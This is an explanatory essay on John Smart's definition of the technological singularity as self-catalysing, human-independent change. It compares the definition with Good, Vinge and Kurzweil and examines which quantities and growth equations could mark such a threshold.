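# The technological singularity defined as self-catalysing, human-independent change that is "effectively instantaneous" to biological humans

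## Where the definition comes from and what it says

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point when technology changes so fast, or so far exceeds human abilities, that human life no longer follows the patterns of earlier history. The word comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, for example by going to infinity. Physicists place a singularity at the centre of a black hole, where the equations of relativity give only infinities. Writers on the future adopted the word in the second half of the twentieth century and have since used it in many senses. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, collected sixteen accounts of the idea, the oldest from 1847, and left the seventeenth for readers to supply.

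The futurist John Smart emphasized how fast change would seem to humans. He started the website SingularityWatch.com in 1999, according to Edge's short profile *John Smart*, and published his definition there on 27 February 2001. In *What is the Singularity?*, Smart (2001) expected "the rate of self-catalyzing, self-organizing technological change in our local environment" to go through a singularity in some 20 to 140 years and become "effectively instantaneous from the perspective of current biological humanity". In later versions he added that the change would be autonomous, meaning it would no longer depend on humans.

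### Rates, doubling times and feedback

A rate of change is how much something changes per unit of time, such as the distance a car covers per hour. Acceleration is a change in the rate. Technology accelerates when each year brings more change than the year before, measured in whatever unit one chooses.

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period of the same length. In *The Singularity and Human Destiny* (Tucker, 2017), a copy of a debate printed in *The Futurist* in 2006, the inventor Ray Kurzweil contrasts repeatedly multiplying by ten with repeatedly adding ten. If x is the quantity and k a constant, then dx/dt = kx, so the quantity grows faster as it gets larger. The solution is x(t) = x₀eᵏᵗ, where x₀ is the starting amount. The quantity doubles every ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k. Something that grows continuously at 7% a year doubles roughly every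 ten years, and it takes as long to go from one to two as from one million to two million. The rate of growth, dx/dt, doubles on the same schedule, and neither it nor the quantity becomes infinite at any finite time.

A process has positive feedback when its output strengthens the process itself, as interest on savings earns further interest. Chemists call a reaction autocatalytic when its product speeds up that same reaction. Smart's term "self-catalyzing" applies this idea to technology. For example, engineers use computers to design better computers, which then help with the next design. The term does not specify how strong the feedback is or how steep the growth is.

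### Four predecessors

The earliest use of "singularity" for technological progress is known only second-hand. In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. In Danaylov's quotation, this progress appeared to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people know them. The remark describes acceleration and a break as they appear to people living through them, and does not mention thinking machines. Another phrase in circulation, that progress will become "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated", is closer to Smart's definition, but Danaylov calls it only von Neumann's "alleged" definition.

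I. J. Good, a British statistician, described the self-catalysing part of the definition in 1965, without using the word singularity. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention humans ever needed to make. His argument therefore also includes independence from humans, since they drop out of the design process after the first ultraintelligent machine. (Alan Turing had partly anticipated this in 1951, when he expected thinking machines to take control at some stage.) Good's argument gives a reason to expect a better machine, but doesn't establish how much better it would be or how long it would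 take to design.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to intelligent machines in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to Danaylov, though Smart dates Vinge's first use to 1982. Vinge compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, and said the world beyond it would pass human understanding. Ten years later Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the end of the human era shortly after. Like Smart, he described the speed of change from the human point of view, writing that the old rules might go "in the blink of an eye" because of a form of Good's feedback. Vinge (2003), in *Technological Singularity*, a version of the essay with new notes, kept the argument that greater intelligence would create still greater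 intelligence "on a still shorter time scale". But for Vinge the defining event was always the greater intelligence, and the speed was its consequence. He also did not take the mathematics literally. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, told a conference organised by Smart's foundation that a singularity is "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

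Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) made the term widely known. He defined the singularity as a future period of technological change "so rapid, its impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed". In his essay in Tucker, he claimed that the rate at which one technological paradigm replaces another doubles every decade, so the twentieth century achieved about 20 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The next 20 years' worth would take 14 calendar years, and the 20 after that only seven. He estimated about 20,000 years of progress for the twenty-first century, which is the total if every decade is counted at its closing rate; smooth doubling gives nearer 15,000. Either way, technology in 2100 would advance 1,024 times as fast as in 2000, and a year's worth of change at the 2000 rate would take about eight and a half hours.

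Whether eight and a half hours counts as "effectively instantaneous" depends on what a person would need to do in that time. Smart has to settle this question, but Kurzweil can leave it open because his definition depends on how deeply human life changes. They also disagree about the place of humans. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, and argued that machine intelligence "should still be considered human" because it derives from a human–machine civilisation, so on his view nothing ever becomes independent of humanity.

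### How Smart's wording changed

In 2001 Smart described the process as both technological change and the growth of information processing, and he called it self-catalysing and self-organising. A self-organising system develops order without an outside designer. This is close to independence from humans, but human engineers could still be part of the system, as traders are part of a market. Smart did not yet claim that humans would stop being part of it, and his definition did not include machines more intelligent than humans.

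By 2003, autonomy had become central to Smart's account of the singularity. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Articles and Books* lists an article he published that year titled "Considering the Singularity: A Coming World of Autonomous Intelligence". He also spoke at Stanford on 20 May 2003, and an audience member, Peter Chou, wrote up the talk as *Understanding the Singularity* (Chou, 2003). Chou copied parts of his notes from Smart's website, so the wording may not always be what Smart said in the room. The notes gloss autonomy in brackets as "human independence". They give modest examples: software that lays out computer chips no human designed, and evolutionary computation, in which a program tries millions of designs and keeps the best.

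The notes also contain a timetable. Smart divided history since 1390 into technological cycles, the first lasting 110 years and each later one ten years less, down to a cycle of 20 years from 2020 and one of ten years from 2040. An "Era of Strong Autonomy" would follow after 2050, with cycles of about five years, two years and one year, each "substantially more autocatalytic" than the last. Each new technology would need less human support as machines increasingly supplied, repaired and directed themselves. Smart places the singularity around 2060, when an AI claims to be aware of itself. Periods that shrink by ten years each time must eventually run out, so the date depends on where Smart chose to divide history, and another historian could divide it differently. The timetable is still a useful illustration of the definition, because feedback, independence and speed all rise together in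 it.

A year later the wording changed again in *What is the "Technological Singularity"?* (2004), an unsigned page for Accelerating Change 2004. This was the second yearly conference of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a nonprofit founded in 2003 with Smart as its president. The page repeats most of the 2001 sentence but drops "self-catalyzing" and "self-organizing". Technological change now becomes "human-surpassing" and, for us, "effectively instantaneous in both the rate and significance of its self-improvement". Self-improvement is narrower than self-catalysis, since cheaper steel can speed up steelmaking without any machine improving its own design. The word "significance" is also new, and guards against the objection that many trivial changes could come very fast and matter to nobody. The page presents independence from humans only as a trend. The Foundation claimed that each generation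 of computers had depended less on humans to replicate its complexity.

The fullest version comes from Smart's website Acceleration Watch, as quoted by Danaylov. Danaylov gives no date, but it probably dates from about 2004 or later, because its opening lists a "technology studies scholar" among the experts who disagree about the timing, as the 2004 page does but the 2001 essay does not. Under this definition, technological change undergoes a "permanent and irreversible developmental phase change", after which it meets one of three conditions: it is fully autonomous in its self-development, it surpasses humans in mental complexity, or its self-improvement is effectively instantaneous from our perspective. If only one of these holds at first, the others follow soon after, which is loose enough to make the definition hard to test.

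| Wording | Change feeds itself | Surpasses humans | Independent of humans | Effectively instantaneous to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart, 2001 | "self-catalyzing, self-organizing" | absent | absent, though "self-organizing" comes close | yes |
| Accelerating Change 2004 | "self-improvement" | yes | only as a trend in computing | yes, in rate and significance |
| Acceleration Watch, undated, in Danaylov | "self-development" and "self-improvement" | one of three conditions | one of three conditions | one of three conditions |

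All three wordings place the event "some 20 to 140 years from now". That phrase should have been updated, because leaving it unchanged moved the forecast later with each reprinting. Counted from 2001 it means 2021 to 2141, and counted from 2004 it means 2024 to 2144.

Smart did not think that humans had already left the process. In his comment on Kurzweil's essay in Tucker, he called human beings "selective catalysts, not absolute controllers". If people were still among the catalysts, technology in 2006 was only partly self-catalysing, and full independence was still to come. Lifeboat Foundation's undated biography *Professor John M. Smart* explains computational autonomy as "human-independent machine learning" and the singularity as machine intelligence that surpasses humans. It does not mention speed, which was the point of the 2001 sentence.

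### Schools and common features

In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted definitions of the singularity into three schools. The accelerating-change school, whose main figure is Kurzweil, extrapolates trends such as the growth of computing power to predict what will become possible and when. The event-horizon school follows Vinge. According to the discussion site LessWrong, he reasoned that predicting an agent requires being at least as smart as it is, so the future becomes unpredictable once agents smarter than humans exist. The third school, the intelligence explosion, originated with Good, and Yudkowsky counts himself as a member.

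Smart belongs mostly to the first school. He reasons from a long historical acceleration, and his foundation is named after the study of it. He borrows "self-improvement" from the third school. In 2001 he rejected the main claim of the second, that events after the singularity must be incomprehensible to existing humans.

Yudkowsky argued, in Danaylov's summary, that many definitions of the singularity contradict one another. Kurzweil, for example, extends present trends past the arrival of self-improving AI, but in Good's account, intelligence jumps above the trend at that point. Smart has the same difficulty when he uses a historical series to date an event that is supposed to be a change of phase. A trend can still fit with a change of phase if its periods keep shrinking, as in Smart's 2003 timetable, because such a series leads up to a break, while a steady exponential does not.

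Eden (2016), in *The Technological Singularity*, identified three features shared by careful accounts of a singularity in the mid-twenty-first century, namely superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Smart's first wording includes acceleration, and also discontinuity, in the claim that the rate "will undergo a singularity". Superintelligence does not appear in Smart's definition until 2004. The Acceleration Watch version includes all three features, with the phase change as the discontinuity.

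Smart's definition has two elements missing from Eden's list. The change is independent of humans, and a human observer determines what counts as instantaneous. Other writers measure the speed of change differently. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* allows the change a decade at most. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, compares it with past change, so that the next five minutes bring more change than the last million years. The philosopher David Chalmers (2016), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes a loose sense of the word, in which ever more rapid technological change leads to unpredictable consequences, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence "go to infinity". Smart's "effectively" places him between the two, because his definition requires change too fast for a biological human to follow, but not infinitely fast.

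Across its wordings, the definition has four parts. The first is what changes, which Smart calls technological change, information processing or self-improvement, depending on the year. Second, the change must speed itself up. Third, it must run without human work. Fourth, it must be so fast that it seems instantaneous to a biological human. Intelligence beyond the human level could drive the acceleration and make the process independent of humans, but Smart's original sentence did not include it.

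## What is changing, and what rate would count as a threshold

The rate of technological change can't be measured until someone decides what to count. Smart's 2001 sentence put technological change beside the growth of information processing but gave no figure for either. Two years later he still treated the matter as open. One of the closing questions in Chou's notes on the Stanford talk is what people could measure today to learn whether computation worldwide follows an S-curve, which levels off, or a J-curve, which keeps getting steeper.

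The choice of what to measure matters because different parts of a society grow at very different speeds. In his 1998 essay *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, the economist Robin Hanson estimated that over the last few centuries population had doubled about every 70 years and consumption per person about every 35 years, and he gave a separate doubling time for scientific progress. If population and consumption per person both grow at those rates, total consumption doubles about every 23 years. Total consumption would then meet a threshold of "doubling within 30 years", but population and consumption per person would not.

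### Candidate quantities

Smart's own candidate is information processing, which engineers measure in operations per second or per dollar. According to the economist William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021; introduction reprinted in the 2024 blog post *Professor Nordhaus*), the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, so a dollar bought twice as much computation roughly every year. A rate threshold is easy to state in this unit, for example a doubling every month, but it is harder to say why that rate would matter, because computation is an input and the same operations can go into drug design or video games.

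Smart preferred computation because he thought it was the only thing that never slows down. Bacteria multiply until they run short of food or meet competitors, but he argued that computers escape these limits because each generation needs less space, time, matter and energy for the same operation. If he is right, the growth can continue for a long time, but this does not establish what speed would count as a singularity.

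The same talk used the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson's measure of energy rate density, which is the energy flowing through a system each second divided by the system's mass. Chou's notes give 0.5 erg per second per gram for galaxies, 2 for stars, 900 for plants, 150,000 for the human brain (equal to 15 watts per kilogram) and about 10¹¹ for a Pentium chip. The ranking roughly follows the order in which these things appeared in the universe, which is why Smart liked the measure. But the result depends on which mass is used. Dividing a chip's power by the mass of the whole computer would give a far lower value.

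Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, applied the measure to human societies. His rounded estimates are 40,000 erg per second per gram for hunter-gatherers, 100,000 for early farmers, 300,000 for industrial societies 200 years ago and 500,000 for the average person now. On these figures, the average doubling time was about 6,000 years between early farming and early industry, and has been about 270 years since. This is a large acceleration, but a doubling time of 270 years is not effectively instantaneous to biological humans.

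Chaisson also gives a physical threshold. Humanity uses about 19 terawatts, and its use grows by about 2% a year, doubling every 35 years. At that rate, it would reach about 4,800 terawatts in some 280 years, or 4% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. The waste heat alone would then warm the surface by about 3°C. This threshold is definite, but it applies to the amount of energy people use, not the speed of change. It is also a reason to expect growth to stop.

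Economic output is easier to work with. Statisticians add up what an economy produces at market prices and correct for inflation, so the yearly growth rate is a single number, and a threshold such as 20% a year has a clear meaning. But output includes only what people pay for, so an important laboratory discovery may not affect it for many years.

One way to try to measure change directly is to track the time between historical milestones. The unit is then "an important event", which historians define differently.

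The newest candidate is the capability of AI systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates them, publishes a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a system has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A time horizon can meaningfully double, because zero minutes is a true zero. The Epoch score has no natural zero, so a system scoring 150 isn't twice as capable as one scoring 75, and the score's rate of change can only be given in points per year.

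### Why an exponential has no special point

Under exponential growth, the absolute rate, dx/dt = kx, keeps rising, but the relative growth rate, (dx/dt)/x, is always k. Starting T years later only multiplies the curve by a constant, x(t + T) = eᵏᵀ · x(t), so rescaling the vertical axis by that constant makes the two curves identical. The shape of the curve therefore gives no basis for choosing any particular year as a threshold.

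In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, which The Kurzweil Library reproduces, Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage where an exponential trend becomes noticeable. The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) replied that exponential curves have no knees. The apparent knee moves when the curve is drawn at another scale, and it always appears near the right-hand edge, so it always seems recent.

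One could define the knee of an exponential curve as the point where the drawn curve bends most sharply, which is where its slope on the paper is 1/√2, or about 0.71. For something that grows continuously at 7% a year, changing the vertical axis from thousands to millions moves the knee by ln(1000)/0.07 ≈ 99 years.

In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium, 2006), Kevin Kelly drew the general conclusion that if the singularity is where an exponential looks almost vertical, every end point on the curve qualifies. In his example, Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found that the singularity was happening then. Kelly included a series of pictures by Philip Winston in which a curve seems to turn vertical 30 years from now. When Winston extends the curve by ten years, the part that looked vertical lies almost flat and the new end looks vertical instead. Kelly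 called this kind of singularity meaningless, a phantom that appears whenever people look back on exponential growth.

Kelly's argument is weaker where he uses a chart from Kurzweil. The chart plots the time between major events against how long ago they happened, with both axes logarithmic. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended its straight line to the present day, which made the singularity appear to be happening now. Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that the line cannot be extended this way because the time axis is logarithmic. He is right, because a logarithmic axis that counts back from today never reaches zero. A straight line on such a chart also represents faster-than-exponential growth, in which the gaps between events shrink in proportion to the time left before some end date. This kind of growth therefore does have a special date, and Kelly's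 argument, which works against exponentials, does not address it.

### Thresholds from outside the curve

Kurzweil conceded that, mathematically, an exponential looks the same everywhere, but said that the threshold lies in its consequences. His example was the Arpanet, the predecessor of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists noticed. Ten years later, the same eightfold growth took the network from 10 million computers to 80 million and changed the world.

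This works because the number of people in the world did not double every year along with the network. A yardstick that stays still gives the smooth curve a date. If x must reach some level X, it does so after ln(X/x₀)/k years, and a network that doubles every year needs ten years to grow from 10,000 to 10 million. However, Kurzweil's threshold is a size, while Smart needs a speed. A fixed speed can also serve, since the absolute rate kx passes any given value sooner or later, but someone has to give a reason for the value. (Human response times are one possible source.)

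#### Nordhaus's growth rate

Nordhaus set his threshold for a singularity at growth in economic output of more than 20% a year. At that rate an economy doubles in less than four years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. The number is a convention, and other writers have chosen differently. In 2021, Tom Davidson put the threshold for "explosive growth" at more than 30% a year. Still, anyone can check whether growth has passed either figure.

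Nordhaus then asked what the approach to such growth would look like. Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* describes Nordhaus's main simulation, in which labour is constant and technology makes capital 10% more effective every year. The elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 1.25. A value above 1 means that capital can take over more and more of the work without labour holding output back.

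In a simplified version of the model, growth speeds up because capital's share of total income rises. With constant labour, output grows at the rate g = s(a + c), where s is capital's share, a is the yearly improvement in capital's effectiveness and c is the growth in the amount of capital. If capital grows as fast as output, then c = g, so g = sa/(1 − s). With a at 10%, growth is 4.3% a year when capital's share is 30%, 10% when it is one half, and 20%, Nordhaus's threshold, when it is two thirds.

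Throughout, a stays at 10%. Hanson points out that economic growth accelerates in the model although the rate of innovation never changes. An economic singularity could therefore happen without technology changing any faster than before. It would count as a singularity if measured by output but not if measured by innovation.

The model makes six predictions, which Nordhaus compared with recent data for the United States. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises the results:

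| Quantity | If a singularity were approaching | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | speeds up | slowing |
| Capital's share of income | approaches 100% | rising about 0.5% a year, so roughly a century away |
| Price of capital goods | falls fast | falling slowly, except for computers |
| Capital relative to output | rises | falling slowly |
| Information's share of capital | becomes dominant | rising, but more than a century away |
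| Wage growth | speeds up | slowing |

Hanson counts four of the six predictions as contradicted by the data, because the trends run in the opposite direction. Nordhaus concluded tentatively that the singularity is not near. Some participants in the forum discussion thought he relied on too little data from too short a period. His paper had also circulated as a draft since at least 2015, so the tests provide little evidence about an economy with today's AI systems. They remain useful because anyone can rerun them with new figures.

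Kurzweil also wrote that the law of accelerating returns would allow the American economy to grow by more than 3.5% a year, an expectation that has not held up well. The Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited* compared it with quarterly growth from 2002 to 2024 and found that the record explains his reluctance to make numerical forecasts about the economy.

#### A century in a decade

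*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets its threshold at roughly ten times the last century's rate of technological progress, so that a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate would happen in ten.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate accelerated change by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the decade after 1925. People land on the Moon in mid-1929. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Human thinking does not speed up along with technology, as it would if history simply ran faster. They therefore offer a second comparison, in which technology takes its usual century but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

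MacAskill and Moorhouse think this threshold is likely to be passed because research effort could grow so fast. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year, since the computing power available to run AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of running them about tenfold. If human and AI effort were equal one year, a year later AI effort would be 25 times as large and the total about 13 times as large. But nobody knows how much progress a given amount of research effort produces. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than drug development, which depends on slow experiments.

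The meaning of "a century of progress" also depends on how one measures progress. Kurzweil calculates that the twentieth century's progress would have taken only 20 years at the rate of 2000. By his count, the seven years from 2014 to 2021 contained as much progress as that whole century, so we have already passed the threshold of a century of progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse place that threshold in the future because they treat the rate of progress over the last century as roughly steady. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, accepts Kurzweil's numbers for the sake of argument and finds that the reasoning, taken literally, soon becomes absurd.

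### Counting milestones

Smart's 2003 timetable, in which each period since 1390 is ten years shorter than the one before, shows what can go wrong with milestones. The periods shrink from 110 years to 10 and add up to 660 years, so the series ends in 2050. Smart reached 2060 only by adding a decade for the still shorter cycles at the end.

The end date follows from the arithmetic, whatever happens in the world. If the first period lasts p years, each later one is d years shorter, and d divides p evenly, the whole series lasts p(p + d)/(2d) years. With p = 110 and d = 10, that gives 660 years. If Smart had kept the same steps but made the first period 100 years long, the series would have ended in 1940, and with a first period of 120 years it would end in 2170. Moving one boundary in the fifteenth century by ten years can therefore move the predicted singularity by more than a century.

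In the same talk, Smart also divided the same history differently, into ages lasting 380, 180, 70, 30 and 10 years, each less than half as long as the one before. A series like this has no last period, although infinitely many periods fit into a finite time. Both series end around 2060 because Smart stopped them there.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, made the milestone method more systematic. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he collected thirteen lists of turning points between the Big Bang and the present, which Kurzweil later used for a chart. Modis defined a milestone's importance as the jump in complexity multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumed that all milestones were equally important, so halving the gap doubles the jump in complexity. Nobody measures the complexity separately, so the acceleration comes entirely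 from the dates that the list-makers chose.

Modis fitted both an exponential curve and a logistic (S-shaped) curve to these data and preferred the logistic. On that curve, the rate of change has already peaked and will now fall, so he did not find a singularity. Kurzweil used much the same milestones but came to the opposite conclusion about the future. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis criticised him, arguing that exponential growth in nature is the early part of an S-curve.

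The best defence of the method is that different people get similar results with it. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled his own list, from the origin of life to the information revolution. Andrey Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity and Its Big History Implications* (2018), compared it with the series Kurzweil used. He found that the same simple equation fits both lists almost perfectly, and that its value becomes infinite in 2027 for Panov's list and 2029 for Kurzweil's.

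This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Everyone who compiles such a list knows the recent past in more detail than the distant past. If they all choose events more densely toward the present, their lists will match even if they never consult each other. Korotayev interprets the date as a turning point after which technological change will gradually slow down, and he does not expect it to become infinitely fast.

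Counting works much better when the things counted are alike. Smart's talk included an example from biochemistry, a formula that Richard Dickerson fitted in 1977 to the number of proteins whose three-dimensional structure scientists had solved. That number had grown from one in 1961 to 23. The formula predicted 12,066 structures by March 2001, and the Protein Data Bank then held 12,123. Nobody had to judge whether a structure was important enough to include. But the formula has no threshold either, and a doubling from 6,000 structures to 12,000 is no more of a break than one from six to twelve.

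### Four quantities from 2024 to 2026

The years since 2024 show how much the choice of quantity matters, because the available measures disagree about what has been happening.

By METR's time horizon, AI has been accelerating. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A later correction in *Impact of Modelling Assumptions on Time Horizon Results* (METR, March 2026) lowered recent values by up to 20%. Later estimates put the doubling time nearer four months, including one in *How Fast Is Autonomous AI Cyber Capability Advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026), which used METR's stricter 80% horizon. The latest high value is at least 16 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Task-Completion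 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) warns that METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer, so this series cannot show whether the acceleration has continued.

Progress looks steadier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which shows one acceleration in 2024 and a nearly constant pace since. In *AI Capabilities Progress Has Sped Up*, Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI (September 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, gave OpenAI's newest model 167, a rise of about 16 points a year. But equal gains on the index need not be equal gains on other measures. A linear rise in Epoch's points could be an exponential rise in METR's minutes, so the two measures may not contradict each other.

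Adoption by firms moves more slowly. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing Workers for an Uncertain AI Future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and *AI and Employment* (economist Alex Tabarrok, August 2026). At that relative rate, the share would double in a little over two years. It can't keep doubling for long because it can't exceed 100%. Any measure of adoption must eventually slow, even if the technology keeps accelerating.

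The rate of economic growth has barely changed. The International Monetary Fund estimates that world output grew about 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, and its forecasts for 2026 are similar. This is less than a sixth of Nordhaus's threshold.

| Quantity | Recent pace | Time to double at that pace | Accelerating since 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | from 214 minutes to at least 16 hours between GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview | about three to four months | faster than before 2024; unclear for 2026 |
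| Epoch Capabilities Index | about 14 to 16 points a year | no meaning on this scale | once, in 2024, then steady |
| Share of US firms using AI | from 18% to 22% in eight months | a little over two years | two values cannot show it |
| World output | about 3% a year | about 23 years | no |

If the threshold is a doubling every six months, AI capability has passed it by METR's measure, but the world economy is nowhere near it. Smart's definition permits both answers because it does not specify which quantity has to change.

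The gap can be large even within a single trade. *AI Boosts Worker Productivity — But Does That Translate to Final Outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of programmers who use AI tools. The tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

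## How change that feeds itself grows

Autocatalytic reactions, the source of Smart's word "self-catalyzing", can grow in several ways. A common classroom example is the reaction of purple potassium permanganate with oxalic acid. It starts slowly, so the mixture stays purple for a while. But the reaction releases manganese ions that speed it up, and the colour then disappears quickly.

In the simplest self-catalysing reaction, a molecule of raw material turns into product when it meets a molecule of product, so one molecule of product becomes two. If x is the amount of product, s the amount of raw material and k the rate constant, then dx/dt = ksx. While raw material is plentiful, s barely changes and x grows exponentially. As s falls toward zero, growth slows and stops, so the whole curve is S-shaped.

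Even with unlimited raw material, not all autocatalytic reactions grow exponentially. If two molecules of product must take part at once, the rate depends on x², where x is the amount of product, and growth is faster than exponential. Some short strands of nucleic acid that copy themselves grow more slowly than exponentially. Their copies stick together in pairs, and only a single strand can serve as a template, so the rate depends on the square root of x.

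The feedback in technology could likewise be weak or strong, but it is much harder to measure. Nobody can rerun the history of technology the way a chemist can rerun a reaction with twice as much product to see how much faster it goes. People also disagree about what unit to measure technology in. The raw material is less clear too, and could be energy, money, researchers, or ideas that nobody has had yet.

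### The growth equation

The equation dA/dt = k·A^r covers all these cases. Here A is the level of technology, k sets the pace, and the exponent r is the strength of the feedback. Dividing by A gives the relative growth rate, k·A^(r−1). As A grows, this rate falls if r is below 1, stays constant if r is 1, and rises if r is above 1.

For any r other than 1, the solution is A^(1−r) = A₀^(1−r) + (1−r)kt, where A₀ is the starting level. Growth is linear if r is 0, quadratic if r is 1/2, and slower than exponential for every r between 0 and 1. If r is 1, the solution is the exponential A₀·e^(kt).

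When r is greater than 1, the term (1−r)kt is negative, so the right-hand side shrinks and reaches zero after a time of 1/((r−1)g₀), where g₀ is the initial relative growth rate. At that time A becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, and its end point is a mathematical singularity.

Suppose r = 1.5, k = 1 and A starts at 1, with time in years. Then A = 1/(1 − t/2)². The first doubling takes about 0.59 years, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29, each about 71% as long as the one before. After ten doublings, A has grown about a thousandfold, and it reaches infinity 23 days later, two years after the start.

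| Exponent r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | A after 1.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 years | 1.17 years | 1.66 years | 3.8 |
| 1 | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.59 years | 0.41 years | 0.29 years | 400 |

The three curves look similar for the first few months, so it is hard to estimate r from a short record. The economist Ihor Kendiukhov showed how much depends on it in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020). Kendiukhov assumed that computers were a hundred times less capable than a human brain and doubled in performance every 18 months, so they would match the brain after ten years. The machines would then take over the engineering, the exponent would jump from 1 to 2, and performance would become infinite about 2.2 years later.

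Even an error by a factor of 100,000 in the estimate of the brain would move the date by less than 25 years. But if the exponent after the switch were 1.1 instead of 2, the last stage would take about 22 years. Kendiukhov presents the numbers only as an illustration, and points out that the trend before the switch cannot be used to predict how growth will behave after it.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

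Raising A to a power is only one way to describe feedback. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord examined what happens in general, when the rate of change is some function f(A). Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the time that each small gain takes. If A grows at the rate f(A), a small gain dA takes the time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

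t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

If this integral is finite and f(A) is always positive, A reaches infinity at time t*. Otherwise it never does. For f(A) = A^1.5 and a starting level of 1, the integral is 2, which matches the two years in the example.

Ord's counterexample is dA/dt = A·log A. The relative growth rate of A is log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually outgrows every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A·log A) is infinite, so A never reaches infinity. The solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t, an exponential of an exponential. If A starts at 2, it is about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

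Kendiukhov had made the same point in 2020, and Ord found that Kurzweil had preferred this equation as early as 2003, because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. It could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. Ord concedes that the range between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow in equations of this kind. Replacing log A with (log A)² is enough to bring the singularity back. (The range becomes much wider once each round of improvement takes time, since Ord shows that a singularity then requires the cycle time to shrink toward zero.)

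Smart's definition does not require growth to become infinite. In Ord's counterexample, with time measured in years, A is doubling about every 24 minutes after ten years. That could well seem instantaneous to a biological human, even though the equation never reaches a singularity. But with an exponent of 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last. Both processes are self-catalysing, so the first part of Smart's definition does not imply that the growth rate will rise, let alone that it will reach a singularity.

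### Feedback that helps and feedback that sustains itself

Almost every technology helps to improve itself to some extent, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test. The paper calls an acceleration in AI self-sustaining if AI systems are enough to produce it while all outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power, stay constant.

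Cunningham and colleagues state the threshold as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If a 1% rise in A increases the rate of new improvements by more than 1%, the growth rate rises and the acceleration sustains itself. If it increases that rate by less than 1%, growth slows. In the equation above, this elasticity is r. When there are several loops, they multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the results.

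The condition about outside inputs matters because growing inputs can hide weak feedback. A field can advance quickly for decades because governments and companies keep hiring more researchers, even if its own products hardly help its research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates speed from feedback with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. An epidemic grows if each case causes more than one new case. For AI, the number is χa/σ, where a measures how strongly better AI raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of this gain that survives testing and integration, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder.

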